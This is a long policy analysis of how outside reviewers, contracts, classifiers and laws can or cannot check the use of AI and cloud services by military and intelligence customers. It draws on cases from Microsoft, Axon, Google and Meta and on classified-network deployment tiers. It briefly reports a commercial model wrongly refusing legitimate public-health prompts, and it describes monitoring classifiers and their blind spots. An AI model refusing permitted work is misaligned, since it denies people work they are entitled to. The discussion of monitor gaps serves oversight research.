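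Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in 2026. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) covered it on 5 June. Covington had finished its work after September, and its factual findings had not changed. Microsoft did not publish Covington's own report. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that it is still unclear exactly what the military stored on Azure and how it used the material. A shareholder proposal posted by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group in Seattle, overstates what Microsoft acknowledged. It says Microsoft confirmed in June that its cloud held mass surveillance data, but Microsoft had only repeated that it had evidence for parts of the story.

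It is debatable how external this investigation was. Microsoft calls it external in the title of its summary, but in the text calls it a second "attorney-directed internal investigation". The law firm, Covington, was working for Microsoft, which decided what the public would read. Covington had also worked for Microsoft for years, and Smith was once a partner there. Research on auditors paid by the companies they audit gives good reason to worry about such ties, but in this case Covington reported a result that embarrassed Microsoft.

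Microsoft lists five improvements, some of which Covington suggested, but none gives an outsider a continuing role. Microsoft will strengthen its review of national security deals before signing them, re-examine how staff outside the United States hold security clearances, revisit its policies when circumstances change, and give employees more guidance. It has also opened a channel, Trusted Technology Review, where staff can report concerns anonymously.

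The reporting channel may turn out to be the most useful. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. If an employee had reported that suspicion, reviewers would have had a lead like the one they later got from the newspapers.

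Security clearances can also limit what a company's review finds, because someone who holds a foreign government's clearance may be legally unable to tell their own employer what they know. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, had left after investigators from the parent company questioned him about a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. It reported that several managers from the subsidiary's governance department had also left. Globes relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. If the report is right, the first review may have failed partly because it depended on interviews with people who held something back.

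Microsoft's summary does not mention the departures. On 7 May, shortly before the news about Haimovich, the digital rights group EFF had asked the company, with Amnesty International and others, to publish its findings. EFF later said the public should not have to infer a link between the departures and the investigation.

Microsoft kept Israel's defence ministry as a customer. According to Globes, their contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, whose agreements with Israel reportedly make it harder for the companies to cancel. Microsoft could cut off part of a foreign defence ministry's service without much fear of the US government. Doing the same to the Pentagon would be far more difficult because the president's June memorandum restricts disabling AI.

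### Two earlier reviews at Microsoft

Covington had investigated a similar question for Microsoft before. In June 2019 Microsoft's venture fund, M12, took part in a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company. NBC News and others then reported that AnyVision's technology was being used to watch Palestinians throughout the West Bank. PBS's *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition startup* reports that Microsoft hired a team led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general who works at Covington, to check whether AnyVision complied with Microsoft's principles against mass surveillance.

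The team reported in March 2020. According to the summary in M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020), the available evidence showed that AnyVision's technology did not power a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank and never had. Covington could not substantiate a breach, but it confirmed that Israel used the technology at checkpoints on the way into Israel (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision*). People who must pass a face scanner to get to work might well call that mass surveillance, so the result depended a good deal on how the reviewers defined the term.

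Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition. It explained that a minority shareholder has little control over how a company uses sensitive technology, and that it would focus on commercial relationships, where it had more control. Microsoft had such a relationship with the Israeli defence ministry, yet five years later it learned from a newspaper how the ministry might be using its cloud.

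The other review began when investors, led by a Californian religious order, made a shareholder proposal about the harm that police and immigration authorities might do with Microsoft's products, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021). Microsoft agreed in October 2021 to pay for an independent assessment and publish it, and the shareholders withdrew their proposal, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*.

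The law firm Foley Hoag did the work. Its human rights practice had helped draft the United Nations' guiding principles for business, the standard that Microsoft says it follows. The firm had more independence than Covington would have. AFSC's *Facing investor pressure, Microsoft agrees to publish independent human rights impact* reports that Foley Hoag would plan the report's structure with Microsoft, keep "editorial control" of the contents, and consult the communities most affected.

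The result, Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023), is a full public report, unlike anything Microsoft released about Israel. The shareholders' briefing summarises its main points. Foley Hoag found no direct evidence that Microsoft's products had caused or contributed to human rights harms, but it also found that Microsoft had few internal procedures for identifying such risks and reporting them to managers. It made 23 recommendations. Agreements with customers limited what the firm could disclose.

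Foley Hoag recommended that Microsoft consider assessing its business with military agencies. When the briefing came out in late 2025, there was still no public sign that Microsoft had done so. An assessment in 2023 might have uncovered the work with Unit 8200 two years before the press did. But Foley Hoag was writing mainly about the United States and asked Microsoft only to "consider" an assessment, so one might just as easily have left Israel out.

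Concerns about how governments use Microsoft's cloud remain. IPJC cites 2026 reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses it in its crackdown on immigrants, and says employees have raised this through internal ethics reports. Microsoft says it does not believe the agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance. But Microsoft could not see what Unit 8200 was storing, so critics have some reason to ask what it bases that belief on.

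### Axon's vote on armed drones

In 2018 Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, set up a standing AI ethics board of academics, civil liberties advocates and people with policing experience, with staff support from New York University's law school. The board could see plans before the public did and publish its own views, but it could not veto a product.

The board worked well for a while. In its first report, in 2019, it concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. This is probably the clearest case of an outside panel keeping a product away from police. It helped that Axon had no existing sales of the product to give up.

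The board spent about a year on a harder proposal, a drone armed with a Taser. Axon wanted to try it in a tightly limited pilot with police. In spring 2022 the members voted eight to four against the pilot. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had never reviewed a plan to put them in schools, and members had pleaded with Axon not to make the announcement.

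The board published its objections the same day. Within four days Axon had paused the project and nine members had resigned. In a joint statement, they said they had lost faith in Axon as a partner and objected to the surveillance the plan would have brought into schools.

The board's public dissent restrained Axon, at least for a time, after its private vote had failed to. Nobody can say exactly how much the board contributed, since many other people also attacked the idea. But reporters had an unusually strong story because the company's own advisers had already voted against a far more modest version.

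Later in 2022 Axon created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which, like the old board, can only advise. For six years Axon followed the old board's most important recommendation, which was against face recognition on body cameras, but it did not need anyone's approval to change course. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the test as early research and said the technology had improved. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had led the old board, said the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting.

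### Google's council and Meta's Oversight Board

Google's outside panel ended before it had reviewed anything. On 26 March 2019, less than a year after the protests over Project Maven, the company announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition, but it would have had no power over contracts. Google hoped to publish a summary of the discussions.

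More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member of Google's eight-member council, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. One member withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it. The council never gave any advice, so the episode isn't evidence of how well outside advice works. It shows that people will fight over who sits on such a body, and that a company can quickly abolish one that has no charter, fixed terms or budget of its own.

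Meta's Oversight Board has taken cases since 2020 and now has 21 members from every continent, as Just Security notes. Once the Board rules on a post, Meta has seven days to comply unless doing so would break the law. The Board does not examine sales to governments, but its work touches on what governments ask of Meta.

In a 2021 case about a news item from Al Jazeera, the Board asked Facebook (now Meta) whether Israel had requested the removal of posts during that spring's fighting in Gaza. Facebook answered only about the post under review and declined to provide the rest of the information. The Board could still decide the case, but it could not determine how much a government was influencing the company.

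The Oversight Board had more success when it recommended an independent study of whether Facebook had treated posts in Arabic and Hebrew evenly. The company commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. In 2022 BSR reported that Facebook's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression, though it found no intentional bias. Meta accepted some of BSR's proposals. The standing board had in effect caused the company to order a second outside review, which a one-off investigator would have found difficult to do.

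The Board has also depended on leaks. Facebook's cross-check programme gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before any removal. Facebook had told the Board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, but in September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal documents showing that it covered millions of accounts. The Board publicly rebuked Facebook for not being fully forthcoming and then examined the whole programme.

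The Board can make binding rulings on individual posts, but it has had little influence over Meta's larger decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without asking the Board first. The Board criticised Meta for acting hastily, and the founding member who wrote the Just Security essay publicly denounced the changes, but Meta kept the policy. A similar board for defence work could have the same weakness if it could rule on individual uses of a model but had no say in whether the company signed the contract.

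### Why some reviews changed what a company did

| Review | Evidence from outside the company | What reviewers could use | Who controlled publication | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyVision audit, 2019–20 | Press reports | An audit of AnyVision | The two companies, with Covington's summary | Sold its stake despite a clean result |
| Foley Hoag, 2021–23 | Views of affected communities | Microsoft's policies and practices | Foley Hoag | Kept the business |
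| Microsoft's first review, 2025 | Press reports of military sales | Staff interviews and documents | Microsoft | Kept the business |
| Covington review, 2025–26 | Leaked documents and a named unit | Business records | Microsoft | Cut some services to one unit |
| Axon's board on drones, 2022 | None needed | Axon's plans | The board | Went ahead, then paused |
| Google's council, 2019 | None | Nothing; it never met | Google | Dissolved the council |
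| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | User appeals and some leaks | What Meta hands over | The Board | Obeys rulings on posts, not all advice |

Outside evidence seems to matter most when reviewers are trying to establish what a customer did. Neither of Microsoft's 2025 teams could look at the ministry's files, and only the team with leaked details found a problem. Reviewers can assess whether a company should build or sell something at all without a leak. Axon's board needed only the company's plan and its own judgement. This is encouraging for a body like the one Turner designed, which would mostly read contracts before anyone signed them. It would have more difficulty checking later whether the customer was keeping to the terms.

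The power to publish made a difference at Axon, where the chief executive had ignored a private vote. An adviser who reports only to management, as David Kris appears to do at OpenAI, could not publish. But a public report puts pressure on a company only if it contains something the company would rather not defend. Foley Hoag also controlled its own report, and no one has shown that Microsoft gave up any police or immigration contract because of it.

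The sums at stake were small in every case where a company gave something up. Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years from Unit 8200, but its revenue in the 2025 financial year was more than $280 billion. Microsoft's stake in AnyVision was minor, and Axon's drone did not yet exist. None of these companies had to choose between following a reviewer's advice and keeping a customer it could not easily do without. Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2026, but without an outside reviewer.

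The AnyVision audit shows why outside reviews may not explain what companies did afterwards. The reviewers cleared AnyVision, but Microsoft still divested, so the finding cannot have been the whole reason. The same doubt applies to Microsoft's decision to cut services to Unit 8200. By September 2025 Microsoft faced employee protests, a shareholder campaign and possible legal trouble in Europe, where the data was stored. It might have cut the services without Covington's review, or it might have ordered the review because it was already prepared to act.

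Seven cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly when four come from one company. They also include only reviews that became public. If reviewers quietly talked a company out of a bad contract, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Routine checks, such as those that members of the Global Network Initiative undergo on privacy and free expression, also attract little attention. The full record of outside review could therefore be better or worse than these seven cases.

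Still, Microsoft's first review alone shows that "no evidence" does not always mean there was nothing to find, even when the company has hired an outside firm and interviewed dozens of people. We cannot draw a similar lesson about classified work for a company's own government, because the published accounts do not show that any of these reviewers read a classified contract. Covington used evidence from Microsoft's own business records, including information on how much storage the ministry used. A developer may have no such information if its model runs on a network the developer cannot access.

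## How much of a classified deployment can a reviewer see?

A developer may hold the full text of every request on some classified networks and nothing on others. In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, the published version of his design, Turner sorts deployments by how much the developer holds. His three tiers are the company's own cloud, a connected system on the customer's premises, and an air-gapped network.

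A hypothetical request illustrates how they differ. An army intelligence analyst gives a model a file of the movements of 40,000 phones and asks which of them stopped near a certain warehouse on at least three nights. The model returns eleven phone numbers. Both of Turner's standards apply, because the file covers thousands of people nobody suspects of anything and an officer may later use the numbers to choose a target.

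### The same request on three networks

When the model runs in the developer's own cloud, the developer can record the analyst's account, the time, the question, the file, the answer and any other software the model used. A classifier can screen the question before it reaches the model, then block it or flag it for a person to check. Employees with the right clearance can open the record. A cleared outside reviewer could open it too, if the army and the developer both agreed, and could send similar questions through the system to see which ones the classifier catches. The developer can also suspend the analyst's account.

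How much of this happens depends on the contract. The passages OpenAI published from its Pentagon agreement do not specify how long records must be kept or name anyone outside the two parties who may read them. The developer also might not run the machines. ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's version for public agencies, can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so a reviewer would need to find out which company keeps which records.

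With a connected system, the hardware is in the army's building. The records may be just as complete, but the army holds them, and the developer sees only what passes over the connection. That could be the full text of requests, or only counts and classifier scores. From a score, the developer might learn that someone asked a suspicious question on a given day, but not what it was.

Turner accepts connected systems for sensitive work if the contract guarantees the connection and gives the company's cleared staff access. If the customer obstructs monitoring, the company has to suspend its services within 15 days unless the customer restores enough access. Suspending them may be difficult once the customer has disconnected the system, unless the developer built the software to stop working without a regular outside signal. Under the June presidential memorandum, an American agency would probably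 refuse such a mechanism.

On an air-gapped network, the request and the answer never leave the site. The developer can't see or stop the request, and the army may log everything or nothing. An outside reviewer would need the army's permission to visit, and could read only the records the army had kept. Turner would not allow the phone request on such a network. He would limit air-gapped systems to work such as translation, speech-to-text and predicting when equipment needs repair, and wants the company to supply models that can do little else. The company's researchers would remove the capabilities needed for targeting and profiling, and the licence would lapse after 12 months unless the company renewed it.

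Removing capabilities from a model is imperfect, and a customer who has the weights can try to train the capabilities back in. Turner accepts this and asks only that restoring them take more effort than it is worth, given that the customer could get a general-purpose model elsewhere. That condition becomes easier to meet as freely available models improve. The German broadcaster DW reported that Reflection, one of the companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, makes open-source AI. Customers can run an open-source model without its developer knowing. Turner's rule could keep one company's model out of an unmonitored targeting system, but the customer could still use another model.

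### When an integrator stands in between

Many military users use the model through a contractor's product rather than a chatbot. They might click on a map, for example, and the product then writes the request to the model. In the phone example, the contractor's software might keep the file in its own database, ask a model to write a search, and later ask it to summarise eleven results. The developer's logs would show two unremarkable requests from the contractor's account. The contractor could know which analyst asked, for which mission, and where the answer went.

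The record may also be split between developers. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that the models Maven's users have tried differ in their strengths "depending on the mission". If an operation draws on both ChatGPT and Grok, OpenAI and xAI would each hold at most part of the evidence.

| Arrangement | What the system can log | What the developer sees | What a cleared outside reviewer could see | Who can stop the use |
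|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cloud | Question, file, answer, account and classifier score | Potentially all of it, through cleared staff | The same, if both parties agree | Developer or customer |
| Connected system on the customer's premises | The same, on the customer's hardware | Whatever the connection carries | The full records, on site, if the customer agrees | Customer; developer while the connection lasts |
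| Air-gapped network | Whatever the customer chooses | Nothing | Whatever the customer kept, on site | Customer |
| Integrator's product, on any of these networks | Requests to the model in one log, users and missions in another | At most, the integrator's requests | The whole task, but only with the integrator's records too | Customer or integrator; developer only where it still controls access |

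Turner proposes a clause that each contractor must accept and pass on to its subcontractors, so that the same limits apply wherever the model is used. He would also require the developer to inquire when credible information suggests a breach, but it would still depend on someone further down the chain to answer honestly.

Michael's complaint about the Maduro operation shows the risk in asking how a model was used. The military used Claude in the operation, according to two sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). A senior official claimed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about this, which Anthropic denied. A developer that sells through an integrator may only be able to find out about a breach by asking, but here the customer treated the alleged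 question as a reason for distrust.

### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its red lines

OpenAI wrote in February that its architecture would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It planned to do this by running and updating classifiers, placing cleared engineers with the customer and keeping cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Everyone doing the checking would work for OpenAI, so "independently" here means independently of the Pentagon.

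Classifiers are well suited to part of this job. They can detect requests to rank people by how dangerous they seem or to plan a strike, as well as repeated attempts to reword a blocked request. If an agency ran the same question on 300,000 names, the pattern would probably stand out too, much as the volume of stored audio did at Microsoft.

The circumstances of a request are harder to judge. The text of the phone request might not show whether the phones belong to people in a war zone or in Ohio, whether the army bought the data, or whether a judge approved the search. An analyst who says the data is foreign may be right, mistaken or lying. A reviewer can see even less of what happens next. Someone may study the eleven numbers for a week or pass them straight to a drone unit, and the developer's record could end with the same answer in both cases. Yet OpenAI's red lines on weapons and automated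 decisions depend on what people do after the model responds.

OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device, so a model supplied under a cloud-only contract could not power them. This is plausible for a drone that has to steer itself while an enemy jams its signals. But a model in the cloud could choose targets an hour before launch and send the list to drones with much simpler software. A reviewer would have to know what people did during that hour to decide whether this crossed the red line.

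The number of requests makes checking harder still. GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, and they wrote tens of millions of prompts, according to a statement in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). That is well over 100,000 prompts a day. Suppose users of a classified service send a million requests a month and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, staff would get about eleven false alerts for each correct one. They would have to ask the customer about many of the alerts, because only the customer knows what a request was for.

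Cleared staff, unlike a classifier, can ask the analyst what the file is for. They may also hear things in conversation that never reach a log. But OpenAI has not explained whether "in the loop" means reading alerts every day or attending an occasional meeting. The engineers it places with the customer are there to help, which may make them reluctant to raise objections. Staff who find something wrong may not be allowed to describe it to colleagues without clearance, possibly including the managers who can suspend the service.

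OpenAI can therefore probably detect crude or large-scale breaches, which is much better than having only a usage policy. But to verify that nobody has crossed its red lines, it would need information that only the Pentagon has.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude's use

Anthropic had far less information, since it could not even read Claude Gov's risk scores. The commercial version of Claude has live safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect a harmful request, but Claude Gov's safeguard could not block anything, according to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

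The company did know in general terms what the military used Claude for. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave examples such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. This may be true, but a company that can't see how the military uses its model will rarely know of an operation it might object to. This lack of visibility would also explain why he could not answer Bloomberg's question about the airstrike in Iran.

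Customers do report refusals that get in their way. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. When Anthropic found out, it worked with the government and partner companies to fix the problem. An agency has a strong incentive to report such refusals but little incentive to report that a model helped with something the contract forbids, so a vendor that relies on customer feedback will mostly hear that its limits are too strict.

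### Cleared reviewers and unclassified summaries

An outside reviewer could fill some of these gaps, but the government decides who gets access. Before granting a security clearance, it investigates the person's background and decides whether to trust them with secrets up to a certain level: confidential, secret or top secret. To see particular information at that level, they must also show a "need-to-know", meaning that their work requires it. The most sensitive programmes also keep their own lists of who may see them.

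According to Fortune (2026), agencies divide up secrets in this way to reduce the risk of leaks, and AI fits the system badly. A model trained on many secrets might reveal them to someone not entitled to see them, but a model given too little information can't do its job. If agencies respond by running a separate copy for each programme, a reviewer with access to one copy would learn little about how people use the others.

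Turner wants two or three of his seven reviewers to hold top secret clearances. The majority would have none, so that secrecy rules do not bind most of the body. The cleared members would read the classified details and write an unclassified summary for the rest, and all seven would debate the finding. If most of them doubted the summary, they could send in another cleared person, possibly from outside the company, and compare the two accounts. The company could not use secrecy to hide from the reviewers that a contract exists, which agency signed it or what its stated purpose is. The annual report to staff would give the number of cases that the full body could not assess independently because of classification.

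In the phone example, a cleared reviewer might write that the system fails the profiling standard because the army is searching the movements of people it has no reason to suspect. An army official could object that this sentence reveals the file's existence, which is secret. The reviewer could shorten the summary to "does not meet the standard", but then the other members would have to trust the reviewer's conclusion when they vote, without knowing the reason for it.

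Turner argues that the government can't classify these summaries, because they are the professional judgements of company employees and not government documents. But Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, covers information under the government's control, and anyone who paraphrases a classified fact has to treat the new text as classified. A summary that gave only a verdict might be exempt, but one that gave reasons often would not be. People with clearances also agree in writing that, if they are unsure whether something is classified, they will check with an authorised official before disclosing it. The army could therefore end up approving the wording of a complaint about its own conduct.

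Turner anticipates such disputes and would require the reviewer to keep reporting concerns to the company's leaders while the company's lawyers examined the government's objection. The reviewer could stop only if an outside lawyer, paid by the company, confirmed a credible legal risk to the reviewer. I doubt this would reassure many reviewers, since disclosing secrets can be a crime and losing a clearance can end a career.

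The government could also deny or revoke a reviewer's clearance. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. It employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. A reviewer who embarrassed the Pentagon might lose access in the same way. Judges and inspectors general are better protected because their access does not depend on a contractor's clearance.

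As a last resort, Turner would have the company refuse any contract under which secrecy rules would prevent it from monitoring its model. This is the one part of the procedure that doesn't require the government's cooperation, but it works only before the company signs.

### The released contract records

People without a security clearance depend on what the government releases. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon's AI contracts, hosts the records online. The 400-odd pages include the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, and The Intercept describes many of the pages as heavily redacted.

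The readable parts mostly describe the work, which was meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Goodfriend told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the two sides work together.

The records are much less informative about controls. Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, covers deployment on classified networks. The government blacked out its section on system oversight and all the text under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The testing section is readable in one of the papers that both parties call drafts, which defines these models as having "minimal refusal rates".

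The government has given conflicting accounts of which version of the contract is final. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the reporters requested only final documents and that none of those they received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the readable version was the signed contract, then told them hours later to disregard this. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. The final contract may well lack the language, as both parties maintain, but the public can't check this while the matching section of the February contract is blacked out.

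Even an unredacted contract would show only what the parties permitted, not how anyone used the model. Members of Congress have complained about the lack of information on both. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the committee that oversees the armed forces, objected that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its contracts and had not told Congress or the public how it uses these tools (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Two months earlier, the Pentagon had announced deals with eight companies for its classified networks.

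### The Global Network Initiative

The closest precedent for outside review of secret dealings between companies and governments is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had earlier given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist. GNI's members promise to protect privacy and free expression when governments demand users' data or the removal of content.

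Outside assessors check every few years whether the companies keep this promise. They examine a company's procedures, such as who reviews a government demand and how narrowly that person interprets it, and then how the company handled a selection of real cases. GNI's board, which includes companies and outsiders, decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort.

American secrecy orders left a large gap in these checks. The FBI can demand customer records with a national security letter, and a special court can issue surveillance orders. Companies often cannot legally disclose that they have received either, so they could not show such cases to the assessors. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about the National Security Agency's access to data from large internet companies, including GNI's three corporate founders.

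The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a founding member of GNI, resigned that October. It argued that the companies were not free to talk about what the government made them do, and that even an independent audit would not uncover it. It did not accuse the companies of breaking GNI's rules. Three months later GNI announced that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had all passed their assessments, although the assessors could not examine the secret demands.

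This objection is even stronger for AI on classified networks. The internet companies knew which data they had handed over, so an assessor with legal access could have learned it from them, but Anthropic could not have told an assessor what the military had asked Claude to do.

Some of GNI's method would still work, because much of what a vendor does to monitor its customers need not be secret. An assessor without a clearance could ask OpenAI how many people read the classifiers' alerts, how quickly they respond, and who can suspend a customer. The assessor could also test the classifiers with invented requests, like the one about the phones.

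Companies may also be able to negotiate the release of some figures. In January 2014, after several internet companies had gone to court, the government agreed to let them publish, in broad bands such as 0 to 999, the number of national security demands they received. An AI developer could ask the Pentagon for permission to publish, in similar bands, how many requests it had blocked on classified networks.

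## How does voluntary review compare with review required by law?

A company-appointed reviewer can look at classified work only if the government allows it. Judges and members of Congress have access through their office, and inspectors general have it by statute. Other officials have legal powers over AI developers. Selling a model to an army involves both the government and a developer, but very little law requires anyone to review the two together.

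### Official checks on the government

The oldest of these checks applies to weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A government's own lawyers usually do this, and the government doesn't have to publish the result. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States has not. American military lawyers review new weapons anyway because Pentagon policy has required it since the 1970s, though the Pentagon could change that policy.

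Legal review suits AI badly because AI systems keep changing after lawyers have approved them. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that a system needs a new review once its functions change beyond a certain threshold. Governments would have to write supply contracts that require manufacturers to accept repeat reviews and make any changes that result. An army that wants every new model within 30 days of its release would need many reviews.

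Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, adds a second check for autonomous weapons. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary can waive the requirement for an urgent military need. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads as allowing a person to assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates by itself.

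Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Four years later, the department was still declining to discuss its reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

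Because the directive is only policy, a president can order a new one. In his June memorandum, Trump set the 90-day deadline for an update and told Hegseth to review the directive every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that such a short deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had properly analysed the risks to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents resulting from a system's targeting recommendations.

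Congress legally requires the Pentagon to report on the directive, but not to follow it. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act adds an unclassified notice of every waiver, with the reasons for it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

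Presidential policy on AI has been even less stable. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a companion framework that listed prohibited uses and required agencies to keep inventories of the riskiest permitted ones. Less than two years later, Trump issued a memorandum that rescinded Biden's and its associated guidance. The White House told officials to write a replacement governance policy within 90 days. Trump's memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but its final clause says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

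The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has a firmer basis because Congress created it, in 1978. The chief justice chooses its 11 members from among sitting federal judges. They can read secret evidence and refuse the government's applications, but they usually hear only the government's side. Under section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages with the help of American companies, the judges approve general procedures each year, not individual targets. If the army bought the file on 40,000 phones from a data broker, it might never have to apply to the court.

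British intelligence agencies would have to justify a file like that to a judge. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a surveillance warrant, but it takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, who is or has been a senior judge, approves it. In urgent cases the agency can start at once, and the commissioner must decide within three working days. The act also covers large datasets mostly about people of no interest to the agency, however it obtained the data, although a 2024 amendment relaxed the procedure for less sensitive data. The act would therefore cover the phone file whether or not an AI model ever read it. But the commissioners have no say in whom the armed forces attack.

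Inspectors general audit US government departments from within. By statute, the Pentagon's inspector general can see the department's records and subpoena documents from its contractors, which would include an AI developer. The defence secretary can block an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence but must tell Congress why. An inspector general can only recommend changes, and legal protections have not prevented dismissals. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them. Also in January 2025, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

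Congress also created the Pentagon's operational testing office, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025, and the department's latest budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology, according to Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026).

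The congressional committees have the most power of these bodies, since they can subpoena witnesses, withhold money and rewrite the law. Members don't need a security clearance, although their staff do. But the committees have difficulty finding out what to ask about. Senator Warren, a member of the committee that oversees the Pentagon, complained that it had not told Congress how it uses commercial models. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. These disagreements are unlikely to have made informal answers easier to get.

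### Official checks on developers

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law on AI developers. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

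The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on who the customer is. If a defence ministry lends a system to the police, the act applies to what the police do with it. A developer also keeps its duties for a model it sells to the European public, even if an army uses the same model. So the Commission could examine the model behind ChatGPT for dangerous capabilities, but not a targeting system an army had built on that model.

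California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not count a lawful American airstrike, even one that kills many people. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state could do much about the Pentagon, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations.

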